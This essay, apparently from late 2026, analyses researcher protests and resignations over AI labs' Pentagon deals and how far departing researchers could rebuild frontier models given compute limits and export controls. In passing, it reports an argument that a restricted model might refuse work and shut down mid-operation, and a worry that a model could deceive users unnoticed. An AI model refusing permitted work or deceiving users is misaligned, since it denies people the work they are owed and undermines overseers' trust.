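American law lets almost any researcher resign, and the US military's demands in 2026 gave some AI researchers a reason to. The Pentagon wanted the labs to let it use their models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused, and the government blacklisted it. Google, OpenAI and several other companies agreed. About a thousand Google employees signed a letter against their company's deal, but only a handful of people resigned publicly over the military agreements, and none of them has announced a move to another frontier lab. A forced merger might drive out more people, because nobody had to work for the government under these agreements.

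### The Pentagon's ultimatum to Anthropic

Anthropic had a $200 million contract with the Pentagon that barred the military from using the company's Claude models for mass surveillance or in lethal autonomous weapons, which can attack without human approval. In February, Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, gave Anthropic until the 27th to drop both restrictions.

*In its fight with the Pentagon, Anthropic confronts one of the biggest* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Hegseth threatened to cancel Anthropic's contract and label the company a supply-chain risk if it refused the Pentagon's demands. The label would stop companies that did business with the Pentagon from using Anthropic's models. Hegseth also raised the Defense Production Act, which can't tie individual engineers to their jobs but might have forced the company to supply an unrestricted Claude. Dean Ball, who had advised the Trump administration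 on AI, called combining these threats incoherent. The label usually marks a foreign adversary's products as too risky to buy, while the act is for goods the country urgently needs.

The Pentagon did have an argument. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein, whom Kahn quotes, wrote that nobody would want Lockheed Martin to sell the military a fighter jet and then decide which missions it could fly. He also thought Congress should set the rules, rather than leave a defense secretary to haggle over them with a chief executive.

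Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, met Hegseth on 24 February without reaching an agreement, and refused the demand in a public statement two days later. On 27 February, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to designate the company a supply chain risk. *Anthropic Designated a "Supply Chain Risk"* (Mortlock, Mosman and Levine, 2026) notes that neither cited any legal authority. The formal letters followed in early March. Anthropic was the first American company to receive the designation, according to Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026). It sued in two federal courts on 9 March.

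Anthropic had to sue in two courts because Hegseth had used two statutes to blacklist it. Judge Rita Lin's court in San Francisco blocked one designation on 26 March, according to Anthropic's brief in the other case (Anthropic, 2026). In August Lin struck it down as unlawful retaliation for the company's views on AI safety. But on 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The majority accepted Hegseth's argument that an overly restricted model might shut down during a military operation.

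Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree, because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. Unless the court rehears the case, the Pentagon can keep Anthropic out of military contracts.

### What the other labs agreed to

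OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon on the day of Anthropic's deadline, after publicly supporting Anthropic's two restrictions. The timing angered customers and some staff. Sam Altman later apologized for a deal he called "sloppy and opportunistic" and said OpenAI would renegotiate parts of it. xAI accepted similar terms.

Google signed an agreement with the Pentagon in late April. On 1 May the Pentagon named it as one of eight companies with agreements for AI on classified networks, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026). The others were OpenAI, Amazon, Microsoft, Nvidia, Oracle, SpaceX and the startup Reflection.

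The lawyers who examined Google's contract thought it was the most permissive so far. It says the military should not use Google's models for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human control, but it doesn't oblige the Pentagon to comply. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the institute LawAI, said Google must also remove technical safeguards that block lawful government uses (Nolan, 2026, *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*).

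These agreements added classified work to the labs' business without changing who owned or ran the labs. A DeepMind researcher kept the same manager, pay and daily tasks, but the military could now use the researcher's work in ways he or she might object to. Because the networks were classified, the researcher would probably never hear about those uses.

### Letters and lobbying

Staff at other companies began organizing before Anthropic's deadline. Google and OpenAI employees published a letter urging their executives to refuse the same demands. Groups representing workers at Amazon, Google and Microsoft wrote another, as Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Feud With Pentagon Mushrooms Into Broader Battle* (2026) reported.

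The fullest account of what happened inside a lab is *Why I Left Google DeepMind* (2026), by Alex Turner, a research scientist there. Turner reasoned that Google wouldn't care if 100 ordinary engineers quit, but might care if a few people it couldn't replace were ready to leave. He decided that one such person would be enough and chose Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist and a leader of its Gemini models, who had signed a 2018 pledge never to support lethal autonomous weapons.

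Turner and his friends collected about 250 signatures in a day or two for a petition asking Dean to oppose a deal. Dean then signed a legal brief backing Anthropic, as did other AI researchers, including 17 more from DeepMind. Turner spent his vacation days writing 25 pages of contract terms and oversight rules that Google could offer the Pentagon. He sent them to Demis Hassabis, then DeepMind's chief executive, who referred him to two senior policy staff. Turner says they never evaluated the proposal.

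The lobbying may have delayed the deal. Turner quotes a March New York Times report that some Pentagon officials were reluctant to rely on Google because it had dropped a military contract in 2018 after staff protests, and that the names on the legal brief added to their worries. Turner had recruited Dean and several other signers, so he has some reason to think the brief mattered. Google still signed about six weeks later.

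Nearly 600 employees had by then signed a letter asking Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, to reject all classified work. About 20 directors and vice presidents signed it openly, according to IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'*. A week later, a DeepMind researcher told Nolan that the letter had about a thousand signatures and that many colleagues still didn't know about the deal because Google had never announced it internally. Google told staff in a memo that it "proudly" works with the military.

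Some of DeepMind's British staff tried a different approach, one that would help only people who intended to stay. In May they began a campaign for what would be the first union at a frontier AI lab (Nolan, 2026, *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts*).

### Who resigned, and where they went

Caitlin Kalinowski, a senior member of OpenAI's robotics team, resigned in early March because she objected to how the company had gone about its Pentagon deal, according to Michigan Public's *OpenAI robotics leader resigns over concerns about Pentagon AI deal* (2026). She said she was leaving on principle and did not name a new employer.

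René Mayrhofer, Google's director of Android platform security, told colleagues in a letter that the company's agreement with the Pentagon had made his resignation "unavoidable" (TechRadar's *Google management has lost its moral compass*). He described himself as a pacifist who would not work for a military engaged in offensive warfare. He planned to serve his notice until the end of August and then work on privacy, encryption and digital identity, according to Business Today's *Management has lost its moral compass* (2026).

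Turner left DeepMind because he could not bring himself to work there after Google signed the deal. When he published his essay in July, he was unemployed, had turned down an approach from OpenAI's safety team, and knew of only one other person who had left over the deal, Mayrhofer.

Two more DeepMind researchers resigned in October. Andreas Kirsch said that Google's oversight was too weak for the company to deploy AI safely in military and classified settings. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer in London, had joined in 2023 to work on routing power through electrical grids. She told Biddle (2026, *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*) that she objected to Google's contracts with the American and Israeli militaries. She stopped working the day after Google announced its Pentagon agreement, using sick leave and vacation time until her last day on 20 October. Neither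 named a rival lab as their next employer.

Little of this group's expertise would help a competitor train a frontier model. Kalinowski worked on hardware, Mayrhofer worked on phone security, and Turner is a safety researcher. Jeff Dean's departure from Google in August could matter far more, but Turner acknowledges that no public information connects it to the Pentagon. Hassabis stepped down as chief executive the same month, during what Nolan (2026), in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*, called a major leadership shake-up. The available evidence does not show that either move was a protest.

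### Resignations over safety

More of 2026's publicized resignations were about the dangers of AI itself. *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) reports that several researchers responsible for safety at OpenAI and Anthropic quit in one week in February and warned of the risks. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September and publicly attacked its safety practices. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reports that several colleagues endorsed his criticisms and kept their jobs.

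The motives can overlap. Kirsch also doubted that Google could develop superintelligence safely, and Turner worried that nobody in a classified data center would be trained to notice if a model was deceiving its users. Merging the labs into a supervised body that ended the race between them might persuade some of the people who quit over safety to come back. If the Pentagon ran that body, though, it would probably lose more people like Liguori.

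### What a small number of resignations shows

DeepMind does not publish its headcount, but in 2024 around 200 of its staff, or five percent of the total, signed a letter against military contracts, according to Engadget's *DeepMind workers urge Google to drop military contracts*. That implies about 4,000 employees, so Turner, Kirsch and Liguori are fewer than one in a thousand.

The true number is higher, because the BBC found that other DeepMind staff had left or were preparing to, though it gave no total. Even if ten people had left quietly for each one who spoke out, the total would be 33, less than one percent.

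Some people had good reasons to keep quiet. Liguori told the BBC that she is, in principle, barred from criticizing Google for the rest of her life, and that colleagues feared retaliation (王, 2026, *我为自己的工作感到羞耻*). Somebody who moved from DeepMind to Anthropic because Anthropic had refused the Pentagon would look like any other researcher changing jobs. Noncompetes could also have kept some of DeepMind's British staff from joining a rival immediately.

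Leaving was easier in 2026 than it would be after a merger. An unhappy researcher in California could join the one big lab that had refused the military's demands, probably for similar pay. The small number of resignations under those conditions suggests that most people who disapprove of military work do not disapprove strongly enough to quit.

The military's demands in 2026 were mild, however, compared with forced consolidation. The government did not take command of any researchers, and someone at DeepMind could keep improving Gemini without a security clearance or a military supervisor. Researchers who tolerated the Pentagon as a customer might still refuse to work for it.

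Anthropic might have lost the most staff if it had accepted the military's demand, but it refused, so its employees never had to decide whether to stay. Commentators had expected some to resign if the company gave in, because its founders had left OpenAI over its direction and its employees cared unusually strongly about its principles. After a forced merger, there would be no separate company to refuse on their behalf, and many of them would have to decide in the same week.

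### Project Maven and OpenAI in November 2023

Google's staff had successfully opposed a Pentagon contract once before. In 2017 the company began helping with Project Maven, a program that used AI to analyze video from military drones. When employees found out, about 4,000 signed a petition against the work and several resigned. Google announced in 2018 that it would not renew the contract. It also published principles that ruled out building AI for weapons, but it dropped that ban in February 2025.

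Laura Nolan, who resigned over Maven, gave Fortune several reasons why staff had less influence in 2026. Layoffs had made tech workers less secure in their jobs, and companies hoped that AI might replace some of their engineers. After Maven, Google had shut down many of the internal mailing lists and the social network that employees had used to organize. The Pentagon's response to refusal had also changed. Google lost a contract and some goodwill when it withdrew in 2018, but by April 2026 it had seen the government try to cut Anthropic off from every military contractor.

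A threat to leave worked much faster at OpenAI. Its board dismissed Altman on Friday 17 November 2023 without giving a clear reason. By Monday, Microsoft had offered to hire him to run a new AI research group, and more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees soon signed a letter threatening to follow him unless the board resigned and brought him back. Late on Tuesday, the board agreed to reinstate him.

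| Protest | Signatures | Share of staff | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Google, Project Maven, 2018 | About 4,000 | About 5% | Google let the contract lapse |
| OpenAI, dismissal of Altman, 2023 | More than 700 | More than 90% | The board took him back |
| Google, classified AI deal, 2026 | About 1,000 | About 0.5% | Google kept the deal |

(The shares for Google use the total workforce of its parent company, about 85,000 people in early 2018 and more than twice that now. Most of them do not work on AI.)

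OpenAI's staff could make such a strong threat mainly because Microsoft, according to the letter, had assured them of jobs for everyone. Ordinarily, a person who resigns in protest loses pay and colleagues, and doesn't know whether others will follow. The offer removed most of that risk. Microsoft also had the computers to put them to work and a license to OpenAI's technology. If they had gone, Microsoft would have received nearly everything OpenAI's people knew, with their teams intact.

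Staff also had money at stake. They were about to sell some of their shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, and the sale would probably have collapsed along with the company. Business Insider later reported that some signatories had no wish to work for Microsoft. The letter therefore shows how many people were willing to threaten to leave, but far fewer may have been willing to go.

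After a forced merger, an offer like the one Microsoft made to OpenAI's staff in November 2023 would probably have to come from a foreign company or state. The most likely way for this to happen again would be for a popular lab chief to refuse to join the merged organization and find a wealthy backer abroad. Staff who would never emigrate alone might go with their chief and most of their team.

### Researchers' bargaining power

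Outside military contracts, researchers have had a good deal of influence over their employers. Curi describes a small group of elite researchers who challenged executives and complicated the companies' negotiations with Washington. Labs can't easily replace them, and in 2025 the competition to hire them pushed a few pay packages into the hundreds of millions of dollars. An OpenAI investor said that chief executives had to embrace safety and regulation to keep their best people.

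Curi gives several examples. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dropped a plan to give another $25 million to a political group that favors the AI industry after some researchers openly criticized it. Researchers and other employees also say they helped move OpenAI from resisting regulation toward supporting it, including a transparency bill in Illinois and an auditing bill in California. Anthropic researchers made it harder for the company to reach a new agreement with the Pentagon after the February clash.

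Much of this account rests on unnamed sources and on employees describing their own influence. OpenAI says it bases its positions on what it sees its technology doing. Executives also had other reasons to change course, since the public had turned against AI and some regulation looked inevitable. One person close to the administration complained that researchers had "neutered" OpenAI, but a White House official called the company an incredible partner.

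Employees find it hard to use the threat of resignation as a group. Turner rejected the idea of a large coalition because Pichai could break it up by persuading only a few members to stay. If a few of the more senior people accepted retention bonuses of, say, $15 million each, the rest would doubt that their own resignations could achieve anything. Turner therefore relied on Dean alone. He got the senior employees he had approached to signal that they would back Dean if Dean confronted Pichai, but he saw no sign that Dean ever threatened to leave.

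A government in charge of a merged lab could offer the same bonuses without worrying that a competitor would offer more. But at present, a lab that ignores its researchers risks losing them to a rival. A merged lab would have less reason to listen to them, which might make them more inclined to leave.

### Researchers who support defense work, or stay to influence it

The protesters may not represent most of their colleagues. In a survey of 160 American AI professionals, published in 2020 by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, only about a quarter felt negatively about working on research funded by the Defense Department. Respondents preferred humanitarian projects to battlefield ones. The sample was small and the survey is six years old, so it is weak evidence about frontier researchers today, but it doesn't suggest that AI professionals would walk out en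 masse over military work.

In June 2025 the Army Reserve commissioned four technology executives as lieutenant colonels, including Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's product chief, and Bob McGrew, its former head of research. Anthropic sold Claude to the military before the dispute. It told the courts and the public that AI was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons, a narrower objection than Mayrhofer's pacifism.

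Most of Google's employees did not sign the 2026 letter, but that is weak evidence that they disagreed with it, because many had not heard of it and others were afraid to sign. Turner's first message about the Pentagon in a DeepMind discussion channel drew more than 125 heart reactions, which he calls unusually strong support. However, adding a reaction takes almost no effort, and most of the people who did so probably still work at DeepMind.

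Others disapprove but believe they can do more good by staying. Hassabis once tried to give DeepMind a partly independent board. After Google refused, he came to prefer relying on mutual trust and taking part in executive decisions. He has also argued that AI companies need to work with democratic governments so that democratic values prevail.

Turner replies that staying at Google to influence its decisions achieved nothing when it mattered, because the company's contract contained no binding limits. He concedes that the terms might have been worse without people like Hassabis. He also mentions that Google stopped bidding for a military drone contract, apparently after an internal ethics review, so people who stay may sometimes succeed. Whether or not staying gives people influence, enough of them believe it does to keep departures down. The same belief could draw researchers into a merged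 lab, especially if they thought it was about to build something dangerous with or without them.

### Disclosure by people who stay

On 1 October OpenAI announced that it had fired three employees for allegedly mishandling sensitive information. The company said they had broken the "deep level of trust" it needs to keep its systems safe. Curi presents the firings as a sign that OpenAI's tolerance of dissent has limits. The accusation does not prove that the three did anything wrong, and it does not show that a competitor learned anything.

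If the accusation is true, the information was at risk while all three still worked there. Noncompetes, paid leave and exit interviews would not have helped, because they apply to departing employees. Klaus Fuchs was also still working on the Manhattan Project when he leaked its designs.

A merged lab that made it hard to resign would keep more researchers who objected to its work. Most would probably keep its secrets, but the few who leaked them would have access to its latest methods for as long as they stayed.

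## Whether departed researchers can rebuild frontier models without frontier compute

Most researchers who leave an American AI lab are free to found a rival, but no company founded this way appears to have built a frontier model without frontier compute. Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff founded in 2021, caught up after raising enough money to buy compute on the same scale as its competitors. Mistral, Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines Lab also had well-known founders and a lot of money, but they are still behind or have released nothing. Unlike Anthropic's founders, researchers who leave today can download an open-weight model only a few months behind the best and improve it. A government that controlled chips and cloud services could limit how much they improved it.

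### Four companies founded by leavers

Dario Amodei, OpenAI's vice-president of research, left with several colleagues at the end of 2020 and founded Anthropic early the next year. Some of them had led the work on GPT-3, then the best-known language model, and had written OpenAI's main paper on how models improve with size. Anthropic raised $124 million in 2021 and $580 million in 2022. It released its first public model, Claude, in March 2023, on the same day that OpenAI released the stronger GPT-4. An Anthropic model first beat GPT-4 on most standard tests in March 2024, about three years after the company started. By then Amazon and Google had promised Anthropic a combined total of up to $6 billion, and both were supplying it with computing power.

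Anthropic's spending has grown enormously since. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, an index of the research group's findings, Anthropic spent $433 million on computing in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. At the 2026 rate, the whole 2023 budget would last about four days. In early December its Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest score of any public model on the benchmark index used by Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*

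People who leave a leading lab can overtake it, but Anthropic's founders left when frontier compute was still cheap. GPT-3's final training run probably cost less than $10 million in compute, which a new company could raise in its first round of funding.

Arthur Mensch of Google DeepMind started Mistral in Paris in the spring of 2023 with Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix, who had worked on the Llama open-weight models at Meta. They raised €105 million within weeks and €385 million more in December. They released their first model in September 2023 and a stronger one, Mixtral, three months later, according to *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026). Mixtral roughly matched GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, which was then a year old. SemiAnalysis says it created momentum toward GPT-4's level, until OpenAI's next models pulled ahead. Mistral raised another €1.7 billion in 2025,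 but it doesn't seem to have closed the gap. Lambert's timeline of key open-weight models includes nothing by Mistral from 2024 through the summer of 2026.

Safe Superintelligence (SSI) is the hardest of the four to judge because it works in secret. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, founded it in June 2024 with Daniel Levy, another OpenAI researcher, and the investor Daniel Gross. By July 2026 it had raised more than $7 billion without releasing a notable model or paper, according to SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026). That month the chipmaker Nvidia agreed to invest in SSI and supply it with new chips. *Nvidia Pours Billions Into Safe Superintelligence* cites press reports that the investment was about $5 billion, and says SSI expects to have ten times as much computing power within a year. Sutskever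 said SSI had "research that is worthy of scaling up" and needed a big computer to do so. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) suggested in August that a first model might be close, but no release seems to have followed.

Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, founded Thinking Machines Lab in early 2025 and raised $2 billion that summer. Its first model, Inkling, came out in July 2026 (Ghaffary, 2026) and is open-weight. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) says the company is focusing on letting customers adapt its models and isn't trying to beat OpenAI or Anthropic on benchmarks for now. It is already training stronger models. Nvidia has invested in the company, and the two plan to install at least one gigawatt of chips, which would use about as much electricity as a large nuclear reactor produces. They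 hope to start in early 2027.

Elon Musk's xAI reached the frontier fastest. Musk founded it in 2023 with eleven researchers, most of them from Google, DeepMind and OpenAI. It built a cluster of 100,000 Nvidia chips in Memphis the next year and had a model close to the best by February 2025. Mistral's founders had comparable experience and started at about the same time, but had far fewer chips.

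Five companies are too few to prove a rule, and SSI could still succeed. But their founders are among the most famous and best-funded researchers to have left AI labs, so an ordinary group that refused to join a merged lab would probably do worse. Some founders have also moved to companies with more computing power. Gross left SSI for Meta in 2025. *Thinking Machines Lab*, an encyclopedia article, lists a TechCrunch report that two of that company's co-founders were leaving for OpenAI in January 2026. These founders may have moved for reasons other than computing power, but a merged lab with most of the country's chips could use that advantage to draw researchers back.

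### What the computing is for

The final training run is the easiest part of the computing to estimate. The usual rule is six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, where a parameter is one of the model's internal numbers and a token is a short piece of text. *Inkling* (Willison, 2026) reports that Thinking Machines trained Inkling on 45 trillion tokens, and that the model uses only 41 billion of its 975 billion parameters for any given token. That gives 6 × 41 billion × 45 trillion, or about 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations. Outside analysts put GPT-4, which is more than three years older, at about twice that. Better methods and data make Inkling far more capable than GPT-4, but OpenAI and Anthropic have those advantages too, along with much more computing power.

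The final training run of a model can be surprisingly cheap. The Chinese lab DeepSeek reported that the final run of its V3 model took about $5.6 million worth of chip rental. DeepSeek said this figure excluded all earlier research and test runs. In December 2024, V3 scored 94.1 on SemiAnalysis's combined measure, against 95.5 for OpenAI's GPT-4o.

Those earlier experiments often cost more than the final run. Outside analysts estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on computing in 2024. Serving users took about $2 billion of this, and most of the rest went to experiments and unreleased models. A lab has to try many data mixes, network designs and settings, and can't test all of them on small models because some problems appear only in large ones.

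Departing researchers can save a new employer the most money by remembering which experiments worked. Suppose a lab tested 100 ideas at $5 million each and found that five worked. Someone who remembers those five could in principle save a rival $475 million, the cost of testing the other 95. The rival would still have to adapt the five ideas to its own chips and data and pay for the final training run, so this knowledge replaces only some of the computing.

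Running a model at scale brings in revenue and helps a lab improve the model. Users reveal where the model fails, and Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed labs could dominate in some areas by training directly on this feedback. Reinforcement learning also requires the model to generate huge numbers of attempted answers, so part of the cost of training is the cost of running the model. A group that only wants to release weights can avoid serving customers, since whoever downloads the model pays to run it, but the group would earn nothing from those users.

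### Gains that appear only at large scale

If better methods could replace computing at any scale, a team with the right people could make up for having few chips. Researchers use the compute-equivalent gain to measure how much computing a method replaces. A method has a gain of 10 if it matches an older method's result using a tenth of the computing.

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) analyzed hundreds of published models and estimated that methods became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, or roughly 2.8 times more efficient each year. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) investigated which inventions were responsible by training small models and removing one improvement at a time to see how much more computing the model then needed.

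Most improvements gave less than a twofold gain. All the separate gains multiplied together come to a factor of 21.7, but the improvements gave only 7.9 when combined, because some of them solve the same problems. A researcher who brings one trick to a company that already uses similar ones may therefore add less than the trick was worth at the old lab.

Two larger changes behaved differently. The first was the switch from the LSTM, an older kind of network that reads text one step at a time, to the Transformer, the design behind almost all current language models. Gundlach and colleagues found that the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computing as the Transformer to reach a fairly easy accuracy target, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. They calculated that the gap would be about 77 times at the amounts of computing labs used in 2017, and several hundred times at the amounts used in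 2023.

The other was a correction to how labs divided computing between the size of a model and the amount of training text. In 2020 a group at OpenAI, including several of Anthropic's future founders, had recommended putting most of any extra computing into bigger models. DeepMind researchers, including Mensch, showed in 2022 that model size and the amount of text should grow together. The correction made little difference to small models but a 3.7-fold difference at 2023 scale. Both groups published their findings, so the ideas were not secret, but the founders of Anthropic and Mistral took with them experience in applying them.

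Gundlach and colleagues calculate a total gain of 3,360-fold, or about 2.1-fold a year. The two changes that depend on scale account for 88 percent of it, measured logarithmically so that each tenfold gain counts equally. For very small models, they find a total gain of less than 100-fold. They conclude that better algorithms have helped companies with large computing budgets much more than those with small ones.

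Small teams would also have trouble discovering such methods. A change that helps a lot at large scale may look mediocre in a small experiment, and some useful methods might even make a small model worse. A departed researcher who had seen the large experiment could tell a small team something it couldn't learn by itself, but the team would need more chips to benefit much from it.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) expresses the difference in two equations, where C is a model's capability, A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. The usual assumption is C = A × T, so better algorithms improve everyone's models by the same proportion. In an extreme alternative, C = min(A, T) × T, so the available compute limits how much better algorithms can help.

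A hypothetical team with T = 1 learns the leader's methods from a new recruit, raising A from 1 to 100. Under the usual assumption, its capability rises from 1 to 100. In the extreme case, it stays at 1 because the smaller of A and T is still 1. Real training probably lies between these cases.

The results for scale warrant caution. The largest model Gundlach and colleagues trained in these experiments had 29 million parameters, and Inkling has more than 30,000 times as many. Extrapolating the measured trend that far turns small errors into large ones. The study also stops in 2023, before most of the recent gains from reinforcement learning. Ho and colleagues had looked for the same kind of effect in their data and found it negligible, but later models also tend to be larger, which makes the effects of date and size hard to separate.

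*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* accepts that past gains favored large scale but offers another possible reason. Labs with growing budgets may have looked for methods that suited large budgets. If so, a talented team limited to a few chips might find efficient methods that the big labs never looked for.

### How far behind a small team would be

If the computing needed to reach a fixed level of capability falls by a factor of r each year, a team with a hundredth of the leader's computing can match the leader's present model once the requirement has fallen a hundredfold. This takes ln(100)/ln(r) years, where ln is the natural logarithm. That is about 4.2 years at r = 3, and 6.2 years at Gundlach and colleagues' newer estimate of 2.1.

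These figures assume that the team's compute stays constant. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute used for notable models grew 4.1-fold a year. If the team's compute also grows that fast, the wait becomes much shorter, at ln(100)/ln(4.1 × r) years. But the leader's compute can grow just as fast, in which case the team would still have only a hundredth as much.

| Yearly improvement in efficiency (r) | Wait if the team's computing stays the same | Wait if it grows 4.1-fold a year |
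| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 4.2 years | 1.8 years |
| 2.83 (Ho and colleagues) | 4.4 years | 1.9 years |
| 2.1 (Gundlach and colleagues) | 6.2 years | 2.1 years |

A small team may progress more slowly than any of these rates imply if the gains depend on scale. The formula also assumes that every improvement is immediately available to everyone. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026), which models how cheap AI systems catch up with expensive ones, makes the same assumption and acknowledges that secrecy could slow the catch-up substantially. It argues that the cheap systems will catch up in the long run as long as some progress is still shared across the field.

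The formula can also give a rough estimate of how much time a departing researcher saves a new team. Suppose the leader has secret methods that make its training three times as efficient. A team with a hundredth of the leader's computing and none of those methods has, in effect, a three-hundredth. If a recruit brings all the methods and they work equally well at small scale, the team saves ln(3)/ln(2.1), or about 1.5 years. If the team's computing is growing 4.1-fold a year, it saves only about six months. The rest of the delay comes from having fewer chips, which the recruit can't change.

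In September 2026, Epoch AI published a much larger estimate, that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. It would be wrong to use that number here because it measures the price of using an already trained model. Setting r = 13 would put the small team only 1.8 years behind. The price of using a model can fall because chips get cheaper or sellers accept lower profits. It can also fall while training costs rise, if a lab spends more on training a small model so that it will be cheap to run.

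Prices for using models also fall at very different rates depending on the test. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites research that found prices fell 24.5-fold a year on one set of mathematics problems and 3.2-fold a year on another. None of these figures measures how quickly departed researchers could train a new model.

### The open-weight record

Open-weight developers have stayed much closer to the leaders than the formula would suggest. For each major open-weight model, Raschka counted the days between its release and the first day a public closed model had scored at least as well. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026, and 93 days behind by 3 December. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Earlier models had similar gaps at release, with 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 in 2024 and 130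 for DeepSeek-R1 in 2025.

Other measures give longer gaps. Epoch AI found an average gap of four months since January 2026. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimated 4.4 months from data on the length of tasks that models can complete. *How far behind are open models?* found gaps of 4 to 6 months on tests with public questions and 8 to 10 months on tests with secret questions. Developers may have tuned their models to the public questions, intentionally or not. Raschka points out that closed labs also have private models that may have reached the same scores earlier. Three months is therefore probably the low end of the true gap.

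Even a ten-month lag is shorter than the formula implies. If efficiency improves 2.1-fold a year and computing power grows 4.1-fold, a lab three months behind should have nearly 60 percent of the leader's computing power. Moonshot almost certainly has much less. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has only 7 percent of the capacity of the largest American one, although Chinese labs have also rented chips abroad.

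The formula describes a team that has to reproduce a capability from general progress alone. Open-weight developers also copy the leaders' techniques, hire experienced people and distill other companies' models, and they know that something is possible before they spend money on it.

An ordinary departure therefore seems to leak little additional knowledge. A recruit who tells an open-weight lab how today's best public model works saves it three to ten months at most. The recruit could save it more time by describing methods used in a model that the former lab hasn't released. If a merged lab stopped offering its best models to the public, outsiders would find it harder to imitate them, and the lab's former staff would become more valuable to rivals.

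### Starting from a downloaded model

Departed researchers could download a model such as Kimi K3.1 Pro and skip the expensive first stage of training, in which a model learns from trillions of words. They could then spend their computing on the later stages, where a lab teaches the model to reason, write software and use tools. In a related approach, Thinking Machines has already used data generated by open models, including the older Kimi K2.5, in the last phase of training Inkling, Axios reports. The company's customers can in turn adapt Inkling without building a model themselves.

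Mozilla examined 16 notable open-weight releases and found that none included a full recipe for the training data. A researcher who had spent years choosing data or designing reinforcement learning tasks at a frontier lab could supply some of the knowledge these releases leave out. One who specialized in pretraining would have less to offer, at least until the group could afford to train a model from scratch.

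The starting model still limits what a small group can do. The group can't easily change the model's basic design, and it may not know which weaknesses came from the original training data. Large-scale reinforcement learning also takes a lot of computing. The group would therefore probably get a model that beat the leading models at a few tasks but trailed them at most others. That could still worry a government if one of those few tasks was finding software flaws.

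The downloaded model would also be out of date within months. The group could download a newer one as long as somebody kept releasing them. In late 2026, those releases depended heavily on Chinese companies that needed frontier compute themselves. A chip shortage in China could therefore slow down departed researchers in California or London.

### What a state could withhold

A government that merged its AI labs could also control who else got large amounts of compute, since only a few companies design the best chips and a frontier data center is hard to hide. SSI and Thinking Machines both depend on Nvidia for chips and part of their funding. Barring Nvidia from supplying them would hurt them much more than a confidentiality agreement would.

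The United States already uses this power against China. Since November 2023, exporters have needed a license to send advanced chips to any company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, wherever its data center is. The Commerce Department confirmed this in May 2026 guidance, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig. A January 2026 rule from the department's Bureau of Industry and Security also required buyers to screen remote users and required license applicants to list those from China and seven other places. Chinese companies could still rent chips in data centers they didn't own.

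On 19 November 2026 the department restricted that as well. The bureau (2026) said it wanted to stop companies from using remote computing to get around limits on shipping chips. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that suppliers now need a license if they know that advanced chips will go into a data center that provides significant computing to Chinese companies. The rule covers data centers anywhere in the world and counts linked sites together. Data centers that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a license.

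"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure based on a chip's speed and the length of the numbers it works with. An H100, Nvidia's leading chip of 2023, counts for 15,824 units, so the limit is about 760 H100s. At 40 percent of their maximum speed, a typical rate for a large job, 760 H100s would need about 14 months to repeat Inkling's final training run, with no time left for experiments. A Beijing lab that hired a researcher from a merged American lab could therefore lack the chips to use much of what the researcher knew.

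The rule does much less about leavers who go elsewhere. It depends on where a company has its headquarters, so a startup in Paris or London with no Chinese parent could still rent as much computing as it could pay for. The rule does require a license for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for companies based in the United States. It also restores earlier requirements for several other groups of countries. Washington could use these licenses to refuse chips to a lab set up for American leavers by a wealthy foreign backer. To stop such a lab in Europe, it would have to extend the controls to close allies.

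Export rules also don't limit what an American startup can buy at home. A law creating a merged lab could require a license for large chip purchases or long cloud rentals, and it could bar the merged lab from selling its models to rivals. Departed researchers would then lose access to the best AI assistants for their own research and have to rely on open-weight ones. But a low licensing threshold would also affect universities and ordinary businesses, and a high one would leave room for a capable small lab.

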